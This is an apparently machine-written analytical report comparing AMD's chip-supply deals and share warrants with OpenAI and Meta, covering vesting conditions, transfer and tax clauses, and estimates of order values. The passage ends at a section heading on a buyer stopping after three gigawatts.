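# Meta's AMD chip deal of February 2026 compared with OpenAI's of October 2025, and whether it is AMD's standard offer

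## What AMD agreed with OpenAI and with Meta

Advanced Micro Devices (AMD) is an American designer of processors for personal computers, servers and artificial intelligence. In October 2025 it agreed to supply up to 6 gigawatts of AI chips to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. In February 2026 it agreed to supply the same quantity to Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. With each order AMD gave the buyer a warrant, a right to buy new shares at a fixed price until a set date. Each warrant covers up to 160 million AMD shares, about 10% of the company, at one cent a share.

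AMD issued the two warrants 141 days apart. Both deals begin with one gigawatt of MI450 chips, starting in the second half of 2026. Each buyer is bound to purchase only that first gigawatt. The other five gigawatts are optional, and most of the shares in each warrant depend on the buyer purchasing them. The dates and main terms below come from AMD's filings with the US securities regulator, *Form 8-K* (2025) and *Form 8-K* (2026), and from its press releases, AMD (2025) and AMD (2026).

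| | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Warrant issued | October 5, 2025 | February 23, 2026 |
| Deal announced | October 6, 2025 | February 24, 2026 |
| Warrant expires | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031 |
| Largest possible order | 6 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
| Binding commitment | First gigawatt | First gigawatt |
| Chips in the first gigawatt | MI450 series | Custom chip based on the MI450 |
| Shares under the warrant | Up to 160 million | Up to 160 million |
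| Price the buyer pays per share | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| AMD share price needed for the last shares | $600 | $600 |

AMD's shares rose 23.7% on the day of the OpenAI deal, closing at $203.70 (Rajput and Ansari, 2025), and 8% on the day of the Meta deal (SiliconANGLE, *AMD shares jump 8% on $100B+ AI chip deal with Meta*, 2026). Each rise reflects investors' view of both the expected sales and the shares AMD may hand over, so it doesn't measure what the warrants cost.

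Deliveries are at an early stage. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts in November 2026 that volume shipments had begun in the third quarter and that OpenAI and Meta both had their first racks of the new chips running (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*).

### How the warrants work

A warrant's exercise price is what the holder pays per share. Companies commonly set it near or above the market price, so that the holder profits only if the shares rise. AMD set it at one cent. OpenAI or Meta would pay $1.6 million for all 160 million shares, which is very little for companies of their size, so the harder part is meeting the conditions attached to the shares.

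An invented example shows how such conditions fit together. An oven maker has 1,000 shares, trading at $20. It wants a bakery chain to buy 100 ovens, so it gives the chain a warrant for 100 new shares at one cent each, good for five years. The shares come in two portions, or tranches, of 50. The first tranche vests, meaning that the chain has earned it, once the chain has bought 50 ovens and the oven maker's share price has reached $25. The second vests once the chain has bought all 100 ovens and the share price has reached $40. Vested shares become exercisable, meaning that the chain can buy them at one cent each, only once the chain has the ovens baking in its shops.

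If the chain buys and installs 50 ovens and the share price reaches $30, the chain pays 50 cents for 50 shares worth $1,500. If it then buys the other 50 ovens but the share price doesn't reach $40 within the five years, the remaining tranche lapses, leaving the chain with 100 ovens and 50 shares. The oven maker's other shareholders bear the cost through dilution, the fall in their percentage of the company. Their 1,000 shares used to be the whole company and are now 1,000 out of 1,050, or about 95%.

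AMD's warrants for OpenAI and Meta have the same structure. The first tranche vests with the first gigawatt, and later tranches vest as purchases grow toward 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also pass a series of thresholds, the last of which is $600, almost three times its closing price on the day of the OpenAI announcement. A buyer could therefore order all 6 gigawatts and still not receive every share.

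OpenAI and Meta can each hold vested shares that they cannot yet take. According to AMD's October 2025 filing, a tranche of OpenAI's warrant vests based on purchases and share price, and OpenAI must then meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the tranche. The filing on Meta's warrant has the same order of steps. AMD's press release on the OpenAI deal, issued the same day as the filing, blurred the distinction by listing "technical and commercial milestones" among the conditions for vesting.

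### Why the orders are in gigawatts

A gigawatt is a billion watts, which SiliconANGLE compares to the electricity use of roughly several hundred thousand homes. A one-gigawatt order is for enough chips and servers to draw that much power together.

The deals are measured in gigawatts partly because electricity limits how fast anyone can build. A data center can't run its chips without a grid connection, so supplier and customer plan around power. Su said of the OpenAI order that AMD was planning "multiple quarters out, ensuring that the power is available", as quoted in Constellation Research's *AMD's data center, PC units shine in Q3*. A year later, an analyst asked her whether AMD's customers had the money and land for the roughly 3 gigawatts of AMD equipment they plan to install in 2027. Kovar reported her answer that AMD knew which data centers and locations the chips were going to.

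Gigawatts also suit contracts that span several generations of chips, as both of these do. AMD plans to release its MI500 series in 2027 and its MI600 series in 2028, according to *AAI 2026* (2026), the announcement from its July product event. Both dates fall well within the life of the warrants. If the contracts had counted chips instead, the companies would have had to guess how much work a 2028 chip will do and how much power it will need.

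The deals are hard to value because they are measured in gigawatts, which don't determine the number of chips or their price. Su said only that Meta's order was worth "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026).

### The MI450 and Helios

The MI450 belongs to AMD's Instinct line of graphics processing units, or GPUs. GPUs do many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of AI models, and companies now buy them by the hundred thousand to train and run those models. The MI450 follows the MI355X, which was AMD's best AI chip when OpenAI signed its deal. It has 432 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with the older chip's 288, according to SiliconANGLE's report on the Meta deal and its *OpenAI to buy $10B+ worth of AMD hardware, stock through new partnership* (2025). Memory matters because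 a running model has to be held in it, and a large model takes up the memory of many chips. The version that went into production in 2026 is called the MI455X, so later documents tend to use that name. Meta is getting a variant that AMD has adapted to Meta's workloads.

Helios is the rack that holds the chips, and AMD sells it as a single system. Each rack combines 72 GPUs, 18 of AMD's general-purpose server processors, the networking that connects them, and AMD's software. Before Meta ordered the rack, it and AMD had developed the design together through the Open Compute Project, a group in which companies share plans for data-center hardware.

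Helios is also AMD's first rack-scale AI product, and AMD launched it on July 23, 2026, more than nine months after OpenAI signed its deal and five months after Meta signed. Both companies committed to a gigawatt of equipment that no customer had yet used on a large scale. A buyer might well want some payment for taking that risk, though neither company has described the warrant that way.

### AMD and Nvidia before October 2025

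Nvidia dominated the market that AMD was trying to enter. AMD had sold Instinct chips since 2018, and according to its annual results, they brought in more than $5 billion in 2024, about a fifth of its total revenue of $25.8 billion. CRN's *AMD CEO* compares the $5 billion with Nvidia's data-center revenue, which was nearly $80 billion in three quarters. At that pace Nvidia would take in more than $100 billion in a year, about twenty times AMD's Instinct revenue. Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment as well as chips, which slightly overstates its lead, but excluding that equipment would not close the gap.

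The investment bank Jefferies put AMD's share of the AI chip market at 5% in late 2024, according to *OpenAI's latest multi-billion dollar chip deal would give it six gigawatts*. Newsio's *AMD's deal with OpenAI gives Nvidia much-needed challenger in market it dominates* (2025) quotes a lower estimate from Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence, who gave AMD a "low-single-digit share" of a $250 billion market and said Nvidia had almost a monopoly. The Decoder's *AMD signs a long-term deal to supply OpenAI* reports that trouble with software and networking had held AMD back for years. Those weaknesses affect the case for Helios, because a buyer of a complete rack relies on AMD for much of the work of connecting the chips.

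Large buyers wanted AMD to do better because GPUs were scarce and because they wanted an alternative to Nvidia. In February 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs" and that it was hard to overstate how difficult they had become to get. A customer with a single supplier also has little say over price or how soon its orders are filled. Goldman (2025), in *AMD stock jumps on OpenAI deal*, described the OpenAI deal as part of a wider effort by big technology companies to rely less on Nvidia. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, gave the same motive in February 2026, when he called the AMD agreement an important step "as we diversify our compute". Both companies were still buying from Nvidia. OpenAI had announced an order for 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems two weeks before its AMD deal, as Techzine's *Why OpenAI bet big on AMD with $90B deal* pointed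 out, and Meta had agreed to buy millions of Nvidia chips a week before its own.

Both companies were already AMD customers. OpenAI was using the MI300X and MI355X on a limited basis. Meta had made what AMD called "significant deployments" of its MI300 and MI350 chips, and had installed millions of AMD server processors. Both were about to buy far more when AMD granted them the warrants, so any claim that the warrants "won" these customers can only be about the size of their orders.

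### Which of the two is a hyperscaler

Discussions of these deals often mention AMD's "hyperscale" customers. A hyperscaler is a company that builds and runs its own very large data centers, and the usual list is Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. In February 2026, Meta expected its capital spending that year to be as much as $135 billion, more than 70% above its 2025 figure.

OpenAI is an AI laboratory that has relied largely on data centers other companies build and own, so it is not a hyperscaler in the usual sense. Reporting on Su's forecast for Helios in November 2025, The Stack listed OpenAI and "cloud hyperscalers" separately. AMD made a similar distinction in its July 2026 announcement, which refers to "AI labs and cloud providers". Of these two deals, only Meta's is therefore an example of AMD giving warrants to a hyperscaler.

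### Three questions and the evidence for them

The Meta and OpenAI deals have identical headline numbers, but companies choose which numbers to put in a press release. Two warrants for 160 million shares can still differ in what counts as a purchase, when a tranche vests and what the holder may do with its shares. Only the filed contracts can show how closely the Meta deal copies the OpenAI deal.

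The warrants cost AMD nearly the full value of the shares it issues, because it receives only a cent per share. That value depends on how many tranches vest and on the share price when they do. To judge whether the cost is high or low, one must compare it with the dollar value of the orders, then look at how AMD records the warrants in its accounts and how many new shares will dilute its existing shareholders.

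Two deals in five months suggest, but do not establish, that the warrant has become AMD's standard offer to large customers it hopes to win from Nvidia. The terms other large buyers received are better evidence. Microsoft and Oracle are also installing Helios racks. *AMD And Anthropic Strike Huge 2-Gigawatt MI450 Chip Deal* (Lilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in July 2026 to take up to 2 gigawatts, in a deal that came with a possible equity investment of up to $5 billion. If such customers signed without a warrant, the warrant is not AMD's standard offer. Showing that AMD uses it to win customers from Nvidia would also require some evidence that a buyer took AMD's chips in place of Nvidia's, not in addition to them.

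## Comparing the two warrants clause by clause

AMD announced each warrant in a Form 8-K, the report US companies file with the securities regulator after a major event, and attached the full contract as an exhibit. OpenAI's contract is AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2025), and Meta's is AMD's *Warrant to Purchase Shares of Common Stock* (2026). The 8-Ks summarize the contracts and include some facts missing from the published exhibits, such as the $600 price threshold. AMD made each summary subject to the text of the warrant, so the contract prevails where the two differ.

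The lawyers clearly drafted Meta's warrant from an existing text. Its first 17 sections have the same headings as OpenAI's, in the same order, and its six exhibits have the same titles. Long passages match word for word, including an error in section 5, where both contracts have "it being understand" instead of "it being understood". AMD's lawyers most likely reused the OpenAI text, though both warrants could come from an older template.

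The table below compares the main clauses. The entries on registration rights (AMD's duty to help the holder sell its shares to the public) come from AMD's *Registration Rights Agreement* (2025) with OpenAI and the Meta agreement that AMD attached to its February 2026 filing.

| Clause | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Meta Platforms, Inc. |
| Parent contract | New purchase agreement of October 5, 2025 | Eighth amendment to a purchase agreement of May 23, 2023 |
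| Share count | 160 million | 160 million |
| Exercise price | $0.01 | $0.01 |
| First purchase milestone | Delivery of 1 gigawatt of MI450 series products | Shipment of the equivalent of 1 gigawatt of "certain" Instinct products |
| Last purchase milestone | 6 gigawatts of Instinct products | Equivalent of 6 gigawatts of "certain" Instinct products |
| Price thresholds | Rising to $600, plus "stock performance thresholds" | Rising to $600 |
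| Exercise conditions | Technical and commercial, details not public | Technical and commercial, details not public |
| Expiry | October 5, 2030 | February 23, 2031, with 180 more days for pending regulatory approvals |
| Transfer of the warrant without AMD's consent | Within OpenAI's corporate group, or to outside investors if OpenAI risks becoming an investment company | To companies that Meta controls |
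| Sale of the shares | Free under securities law, except to buyers on an unpublished list | Free under securities law, except to buyers on an unpublished list |
| Registration rights | Until October 5, 2033, with up to three underwritten offerings on demand | Until February 23, 2036, with one underwritten offering on demand and up to five block trades |
| If AMD ends the parent contract early for cause | OpenAI keeps only its exercisable shares | Meta keeps only its exercisable shares |

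### The purchase agreements behind the warrants

OpenAI signed a new contract, the Product Purchase Agreement for AMD Instinct Products, on the day it received its warrant. Meta already had a Master Purchase Agreement with AMD, which the companies had amended seven times in less than three years. The eighth amendment added the gigawatt order and the warrant.

OpenAI's warrant also has a statement of purpose that Meta's lacks. AMD described the warrant as "a material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the purchase agreement, and as a reason for it to buy AMD's products in large quantities. Leaving this out doesn't obviously change what Meta receives, but it affects what one can conclude about AMD's motives, because only with OpenAI did AMD put in writing that it was offering shares to get the contract. The closest wording in Meta's documents is in the registration rights agreement, where AMD promised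 help with reselling the shares, rather than the shares themselves, to "induce" Meta to sign the amendment and the warrant.

### The three conditions on every tranche

Purchases and AMD's share price decide whether a tranche vests, and the technical and commercial conditions decide whether the holder can then exercise it.

#### Purchases

OpenAI's first tranche vests after "delivery" of the first gigawatt, and Meta's vests upon "shipment". Goods normally ship before they are delivered, so Meta's tranche should vest slightly earlier in the process. The gap is probably days or weeks, which matters little in a five-year contract. It could be zero, since many sales contracts count goods as delivered once the seller hands them to a carrier.

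Public statements about the timing are less consistent. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the first tranche vests with the initial gigawatt's "deployment", which could mean that the chips must be installed and running, but the 8-K requires only delivery. The wording is more consistent for Meta. On the conference call about the deal, AMD's finance chief, Jean Hu, said the first tranche vests with the first gigawatt of shipments, which matches the 8-K (AMD, 2026).

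The warrants also differ in which chips count. OpenAI's first gigawatt must consist of MI450 series products, but the later gigawatts can use any Instinct GPUs. For Meta, AMD wrote "certain" Instinct products throughout, probably because Meta's first gigawatt uses a custom chip and the companies needed a list of qualifying products. If so, Meta could buy Instinct chips that aren't on the list and earn no shares for them.

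Under both warrants, purchases by the company's affiliates and by approved third parties, which AMD calls "Authorized Purchasers", count toward vesting. This is particularly useful to OpenAI, because it relies on data centers that other companies own. A cloud provider could buy the chips and rent them to OpenAI, and the purchase would count. Meta's filing requires third parties to buy for the "sole benefit" of Meta or its affiliates. OpenAI's filing doesn't include this restriction, though its unpublished vesting schedule may. On the published wording, a cluster that OpenAI shares with a cloud provider's other customers might count toward OpenAI's milestones, whereas a similar cluster wouldn't count toward Meta's.

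#### AMD's share price

In addition to the price thresholds, OpenAI's warrant has a test that AMD called "stock performance thresholds". AMD's later reports make it unlikely that this was just a loosely drafted second name for the price targets. The amended annual report for 2025, *Form 10-K/A*, again listed "stock price targets and stock performance" as separate conditions. In its quarterly report for the period to June 27, 2026, AMD (2026) described both warrants as having purchase milestones and price targets, then added that OpenAI's vesting was "also subject to" stock-performance thresholds.

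AMD hasn't explained what these thresholds measure. They might compare AMD's return with a stock index, so that a general market rise wouldn't be enough, or they might require the share price to stay up for a set period. Either way, OpenAI must meet one more condition than Meta. This is the clearest public difference that could change how many shares each company receives. OpenAI's warrant may still not be harder to earn overall, because Meta's intermediate price thresholds could be higher.

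#### Technical and commercial conditions

The last set of conditions is in Exhibit F of each warrant, and AMD has published no examples of them. In the 8-K for the Meta deal, AMD specified that Meta must fulfill them, and OpenAI likewise described its own as milestones it must achieve. Their position in the sequence suggests that they let AMD withhold shares from a customer that has bought the chips but hasn't done something else AMD wants, such as putting them to use.

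Section 13 of both warrants lets AMD and the holder amend or waive any term, including these conditions, by written consent. For example, if AMD's share price stalled below a threshold, AMD could agree to lower the threshold to keep a customer ordering.

### A tranche that reaches its share price early

A hypothetical example shows how the conditions interact. Suppose each company's first tranche is 20 million shares with a $500 price threshold, leaving aside OpenAI's extra performance test for now. The last chips of the first gigawatt leave AMD on September 20, 2027, and reach the buyer on October 4.

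AMD's actual share price was above $500 in late October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026), the shares closed at $504.80 on Friday, October 30, after falling 10.88% that day, and at $466.84 the following Monday. The hypothetical tranche would have met its share-price condition before the end of October, almost a year before the chips shipped, but it would not have vested then because vesting also requires the purchases.

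Whether Monday's fall matters depends on how the price condition is tested, which AMD hasn't published for either warrant. If one close above $500 satisfies the condition permanently, the holder now only has to meet the purchase milestone. If the price must be above $500 when the holder reaches that milestone, the October closes don't count. The two rules could produce very different results, since a share price that moves 7.5% in a day can cross a threshold many times in five years.

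If one close is enough, Meta's tranche vests when the chips leave AMD on September 20, 2027, and OpenAI's vests when they arrive on October 4. Neither company can take any shares until it also meets its technical and commercial conditions. If both do so on March 1, 2028, and AMD's share price has fallen to $250 by then, they can still exercise, because the 8-Ks make the price thresholds a condition of vesting, not exercise. Each can pay $200,000 for shares worth $5 billion, half their value at the threshold price. Each can also wait until as late as the warrant's expiry in the hope that the price recovers.

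The holder doesn't have to pay in cash. Both warrants permit a "cashless exercise", in which it gives up a few shares to cover the price of the rest. The number it receives is

X = Y(A − B) / A,

where Y is the number of shares it exercises, A is AMD's average share price over the previous five trading days, and B is the exercise price. In the example, X is 20,000,000 × (250 − 0.01) / 250, or 19,999,200. The holder gives up 800 shares instead of paying $200,000.

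If AMD instead ended the purchase agreement for cause in December 2027, the customer would receive no shares, despite having bought a gigawatt of chips. The tranche would already have vested but wouldn't yet be exercisable, and both contracts cancel vested shares in that position.

### Expiry, approvals and changes to the share count

At expiry, both warrants cancel any shares that aren't exercisable and automatically exercise the rest, so neither company can lose exercisable shares by missing the deadline. The same happens if AMD ends the parent contract early for cause, such as a serious breach by the customer. Neither warrant has a similar rule for when the customer ends the contract because of a breach by AMD. The warrant would then apparently continue until expiry, although the purchase agreement or the unpublished schedules may cover this case.

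Meta negotiated more protection against regulatory delays than OpenAI did. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, a US antitrust law, investors acquiring large shareholdings may have to notify the authorities and wait before completing the purchase. If Meta has irrevocably committed to exercise the warrant and is waiting only for such an approval, its deadline moves from February 23 to August 22, 2031. The extension doesn't give Meta more time to vest shares or to make vested shares exercisable.

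OpenAI has no extension, but this may make little difference. AMD must issue OpenAI's shares within five business days of the exercise or the end of the antitrust review, whichever is later, so it appears to owe them even if the review ends after the warrant expires. OpenAI does have less say in the process than Meta. AMD controls the strategy for getting approvals for OpenAI's shares, while AMD and Meta control it jointly for Meta's and must make their filings within 20 business days. Meta also helps calculate the market price used for a cashless exercise, which AMD calculates alone for OpenAI.

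The two warrants adjust for stock splits and dividends in the same way. A two-for-one split would turn 160 million shares into 320 million. After a cash dividend, the new share count is the old count times the market price, divided by the market price minus the dividend. With a $500 share price and a $5 dividend, 160 million shares would become about 161.6 million. This compensates the holder for the dividend, since it has no right to dividends, and no vote, until it exercises the warrant.

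The published adjustment clauses cover the share count and the exercise price but not the price thresholds. A two-for-one split would roughly halve AMD's share price, so a threshold left at $600 would be equivalent to about $1,200 before the split. The unpublished vesting schedules presumably deal with this. The exercise price is already one cent, the par (nominal) value of an AMD share, and neither contract allows it to go lower.

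### Transfer, pledging and hedging

Neither company can freely sell its warrant. Meta may transfer it to companies it controls, and OpenAI may transfer it to its ultimate parent company or that parent's subsidiaries. Any other transfer needs AMD's consent, with one exception that applies only to OpenAI.

The exception concerns the Investment Company Act of 1940, a US law that regulates companies whose main business is holding securities, such as mutual funds. An operating company can come under it by accident if its shareholdings grow too large relative to its other assets. If OpenAI's lawyers advise that the warrant or the shares create that risk, OpenAI may transfer them to outside institutional investors, including its own shareholders, but not to AMD's competitors. Meta has no such right, presumably because its other assets are so large that the problem is unlikely to arise. This is the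 only provision in either contract that could let outside investors acquire an unexercised warrant without AMD's consent.

The two warrants treat pledging and hedging slightly differently. Pledging shares means offering them as collateral for a loan, and hedging them means making an offsetting trade to protect against a fall in their price. Both could help a company benefit from AMD's shares before selling them. The notice at the top of OpenAI's warrant lists things the holder may not do with the securities, including pledging and hedging them, unless it registers them or qualifies for an exemption under securities law. Meta's notice has the same list without pledging and hedging.

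Meta therefore seems to have only somewhat more freedom. The exemptions to OpenAI's notice apply to pledging and hedging too, so its ban on them isn't absolute. Meta's notice still restricts any direct or indirect transfer or disposal, which might cover some pledges. Neither contract's section on transfers mentions pledging or hedging, and AMD redacted the notice that will accompany the shares once it issues them.

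The shares are much easier to sell than the warrants. Once OpenAI or Meta has exercised its warrant, it may sell the shares whenever securities law allows, and neither contract adds a minimum holding period. In both press releases AMD described the warrants as a way to "further align strategic interests", but a buyer that sells its shares as soon as it gets them no longer has exposure to AMD's share price through them.

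Each warrant bars the holder from knowingly selling shares to anyone on a list of "Restricted Persons" without AMD's consent. The lists are unpublished, though AMD's competitors would be obvious candidates. When OpenAI sells a large block to an unknown buyer, it must make reasonable efforts to check that the buyer isn't on the list, which Meta doesn't have to do. But AMD promised OpenAI, and not Meta, that it wouldn't unreasonably refuse permission to sell to a listed buyer.

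Both companies must also give AMD five business days' notice of large transfers outside the open market. The threshold for OpenAI is 10 million shares. For Meta, it is 10 million shares or 10% of AMD's recent average daily trading volume, whichever is greater, so Meta's threshold is higher only when that average exceeds 100 million shares.

### Help with selling the shares

US law restricts the public resale of privately issued shares, which these would be. The restriction ends if AMD registers the shares with the securities regulator, and each registration rights agreement sets out when the holder can require AMD to do so. Both agreements generally let the holder join an offering that AMD is already making, which is known as piggyback registration, but they differ in which sales the holder can initiate.

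OpenAI can demand up to three underwritten offerings, in which banks sell the shares to investors, but no more than one in any 12 months. It can also demand one registration without underwriters in each 12-month period. AMD has to act on these demands only if it doesn't already have an effective registration statement covering the shares. The underwritten sales must normally take place when AMD's insider-trading policy allows trading. However, a sentence near the end of the agreement rules out underwritten offerings without AMD's prior consent. Read literally, it would let AMD refuse the offerings that OpenAI has a right to demand.

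Meta can demand only one underwritten offering, but it can also request up to five block trades, at most one per calendar year. Block trades are large sales that banks arrange overnight without marketing by AMD. AMD may decline a request if its trading window is closed or if the sale would force it to disclose sensitive information. Meta's rights last until five years after its warrant expires, compared with three years for OpenAI. For both companies, any underwritten offering they demand must be large enough to raise at least $100 million.

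Meta's terms suit a holder that wants to sell in several quick steps over a long period, but they don't change how many shares it can earn.

### The tax clause

In Section 15 of Meta's warrant, AMD and Meta agree to treat the warrant on their US tax returns as creating a "sales discount, allowance, or rebate" on AMD's products, and not as payment for services or as compensation income to Meta. Neither company may take a contradictory position unless the law requires it.

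OpenAI's warrant has an equivalent clause, also in section 15, with the same two exclusions. It uses the phrase "sales discount or allowance", without "rebate". The omission seems to make little difference, since a rebate is also a reduction in price.

The label can affect when the customer pays tax. A company that receives shares as payment for services generally has taxable income equal to their value. A company that receives a discount would ordinarily record a lower cost for the chips and so have less to deduct in later years. For AMD, the label means that the warrant reduces what it earns from selling chips, much as a price cut would.

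The clause is good evidence of what the parties think the warrants are. In both contracts, AMD and the customer agreed to call the warrant a discount for tax purposes, though commentators can debate whether it is an investment, a bonus or a subsidy. That agreement doesn't bind the tax authorities, set the size of the discount or determine how AMD must record it in its financial accounts.

The tax clause in Meta's warrant refers to the "purchase or lease" of the products described in Exhibit E, while OpenAI's refers to the "supply" of products. Meta may therefore be able to earn shares with chips it leases, for example from a finance company that bought them on Meta's behalf. That would fit with AMD's allowance for third-party purchases, but a tax clause is weak evidence of what the unpublished vesting schedule contains.

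### The schedules AMD did not publish

AMD redacted Exhibits A to F in both warrants. The vesting schedule (Exhibit E) and the list of exercise conditions (Exhibit F) are each blank below the heading, so the terms missing from Meta's warrant can't be found in OpenAI's earlier one.

AMD said it redacted information from Meta's warrant because it considers that information both confidential and "not material", meaning not important to investors. OpenAI's published warrant has no such explanation, but it has a confidentiality section, which Meta's lacks, requiring the companies to keep the terms private unless the law or a regulator requires disclosure. The missing pages determine when AMD would issue up to 320 million shares.

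The public can't compare the following terms:

- the number of tranches and the number of shares in each
- the purchase milestones between the first gigawatt and the sixth
- the price thresholds below $600
- how long AMD's shares must stay above a threshold, and whether they must be there when the purchases are complete
- the definition of OpenAI's stock-performance thresholds
- the technical and commercial conditions for exercise
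- the buyers to whom OpenAI and Meta may not sell their shares

AMD also left the purchase agreements out of the two 8-Ks. Both warrants rely on those agreements for the meaning of any terms they leave undefined, so outsiders can't check what some of the published wording means.

Nothing in the published documents supports the assumption that the 160 million shares come in six equal tranches of about 26.7 million, one for each gigawatt. AMD could have put most of the shares in the early tranches, to reward a customer for taking a chance on a new product, or in the late ones, to encourage it to keep buying.

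### Is Meta's warrant a copy?

Meta's warrant copies the design of OpenAI's. It has the same number of shares, exercise price, five-year life and final price threshold. The sequence of conditions, the rules for cancelling shares, and the adjustments for splits and dividends are also the same, as is the tax treatment in substance. Much of the language is identical.

AMD and Meta adapted the terms that depend on the customer. They built on an existing purchase agreement, specified the qualifying products and dropped the investment-company exception. Meta also got more control over regulatory approvals and more time to sell its shares with AMD's help. Most of the differences are commercially minor. The stock-performance test, which applies only to OpenAI, matters more, and so perhaps does the rule that third parties must buy solely for Meta's benefit.

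AMD used the same form of warrant for both companies, but the published clauses don't show whether it granted them the same number of shares per gigawatt, so we don't know whether they got the same deal. For example, the clauses would read the same if OpenAI received 10 million shares for its first gigawatt and Meta received 40 million.

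## Working out what each buyer must purchase

OpenAI and Meta can together buy up to 12 gigawatts of AMD chips under the two deals, but they have to buy only 2. AMD put "Deploy 6 Gigawatts of AMD GPUs" in the titles of both press releases, without the words "up to". In its 8-Ks, AMD reported a binding commitment from each company for its first gigawatt. It mentioned each company's other five gigawatts only as a condition for receiving all the warrant shares.

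### What the first gigawatt commits them to

The 8-Ks give the size of each commitment but no price, completion date or penalty for falling short. AMD has said shipments would start in the second half of 2026, but that doesn't establish when each buyer must have taken the whole gigawatt. The unpublished purchase agreements presumably cover this.

A buyer that stopped purchasing at 0.9 gigawatts would have no vested shares, and would lose the whole warrant if AMD then ended the purchase agreement for cause.

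The commitments may also differ slightly in size. OpenAI must buy "one (1) gigawatt" of chips, and Meta must buy a "gigawatt equivalent", which suggests a formula for converting chips into power. The amount of equipment required depends on which power uses the formula includes. If a data center uses a fifth of its electricity for cooling and other overheads, a one-gigawatt site has 800 megawatts left for racks. A buyer would therefore need 25% more equipment if the gigawatt covered only the racks than if it covered the whole site. The published documents don't show which method either contract uses.

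A gigawatt was a much larger commitment for OpenAI than for Meta, relative to their finances. ARY News' *AMD signs AI chip-supply deal with OpenAI* put OpenAI's revenue at about $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025 and noted it wasn't clear how the company would fund the purchases. At that pace, even a gigawatt at $10 billion, the low end of the estimates below, would cost more than a year's revenue. At $16.7 billion, Meta's first gigawatt would equal about an eighth of the $135 billion it expected to spend on capital projects in 2026. Approved third parties can buy the chips on OpenAI's behalf, but the commitment is still OpenAI's.

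### What the orders are worth

Estimates of Meta's order differ by at least $40 billion. Reuters put it at up to $60 billion over five years, TweakTown at around $60 billion, and The Wall Street Journal at more than $100 billion. AMD's guidance is that a gigawatt is worth "significant double-digit billions" of dollars.

Techzine valued OpenAI's order at $90 billion. According to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*, AMD put the potential revenue higher on its November 2025 earnings call, at "well over $100 billion" over the next few years.

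| Source | Buyer | Six gigawatts | One gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Meta | Up to $60 billion | Up to $10 billion |
| The Wall Street Journal | Meta | More than $100 billion | More than $16.7 billion |
| Techzine | OpenAI | $90 billion | $15 billion |
| VectorShift | OpenAI | Well over $100 billion | Well over $16.7 billion |
| AMD | Any | At least $60 billion | At least $10 billion |

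The AMD row multiplies $10 billion, the lowest possible value of "double-digit billions", by six. The other rows divide the total by six, which assumes that every gigawatt costs the same. That is unlikely to be exactly right, since the later gigawatts will use newer chips.

The two estimates for Meta can't both be right if they measure the same thing, because one is a maximum and the other a higher minimum. There are several ways the gap could have arisen:

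- **A minimum reported as a maximum.** Six times the smallest double-digit number of billions is exactly $60 billion. If the lower estimate came from that multiplication, it is really the least that AMD's guidance allows.
- **Different periods.** The $60 billion is for five years. At $16.7 billion per gigawatt, it would pay for 3.6 gigawatts, so the estimate might assume that Meta won't buy all six in that time.
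- **Different equipment.** One figure might cover only the GPUs, and the other complete racks with processors and networking.
- **The warrant.** One figure might subtract the value of the shares AMD gives Meta. The $40 billion gap comes to $250 for each of the 160 million shares, not far above AMD's $203.70 closing price on the day of the OpenAI announcement. This could easily be a coincidence.

#### A check from the price of a rack

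*AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) puts the price of a Helios rack at $5 million to $5.5 million. Dividing that price by the power each rack needs gives a separate estimate of the cost per gigawatt.

Suppose, for illustration, that a rack and its share of the cooling need 250 kilowatts. A gigawatt would then supply 4,000 racks containing 288,000 GPUs, at a cost of $20 billion to $22 billion. The cost would fall to $16.7 billion only if each rack needed 300 to 330 kilowatts, and to $10 billion only if each needed 500 to 550 kilowatts. The $10 billion case would require at least 7 kilowatts per GPU, far more than racks of 72 GPUs have drawn so far.

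AMD probably receives less than the full rack price, because customers that order thousands of racks can expect a discount and some of the money goes to other manufacturers. HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro are among the companies selling Helios systems, according to Kovar. After those deductions, the rack price fits the higher estimate for Meta better than the lower one.

AMD's 2027 results should help to show how much revenue it earns per gigawatt. If customers install the roughly 3 gigawatts they plan for that year, AMD would take in about $30 billion at $10 billion per gigawatt, or $50 billion at $16.7 billion. The calculations below use both values, which put each buyer's binding commitment at $10 billion to $17 billion and its optional purchases at $50 billion to $83 billion.

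### If a buyer stops after one, three or six gigawatts

The table shows the outcome for one buyer. The last column gives the most shares the buyer could have earned if the share-price and other conditions were also met.

| Buyer stops after | AMD's sales | Optional sales AMD misses | Shares the buyer could have earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | $10–17 billion | $50–83 billion | First tranche |
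| 3 gigawatts | $30–50 billion | $30–50 billion | All tranches with milestones up to 3 gigawatts |
| 6 gigawatts | $60–100 billion | None | All 160 million |

#### After one gigawatt

A buyer that stops after its first gigawatt has met its commitment. It can still exercise the first tranche of its warrant, and the rest stays open until the warrant expires. OpenAI could therefore pause at that point, see how AMD's next chips compare with Nvidia's, and resume buying at any time before October 2030. Meta could do the same until February 2031, if its purchase agreement still allowed new orders.

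AMD has less flexibility, because it must plan production before it knows whether the buyer will place the optional orders. Su told analysts in November 2026 that AMD was working with suppliers to secure silicon wafers, packaging, memory and other components. If AMD reserved these for a second gigawatt and the buyer declined it, AMD would have to find another customer or bear the cost.

If the buyer bought fewer chips than planned, AMD wouldn't issue the shares attached to the missing sales, which would partly compensate AMD's shareholders. The buyer would lose its chance at those shares and some of the value of the work it had done to run its models on AMD's chips.

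#### After three gigawatts

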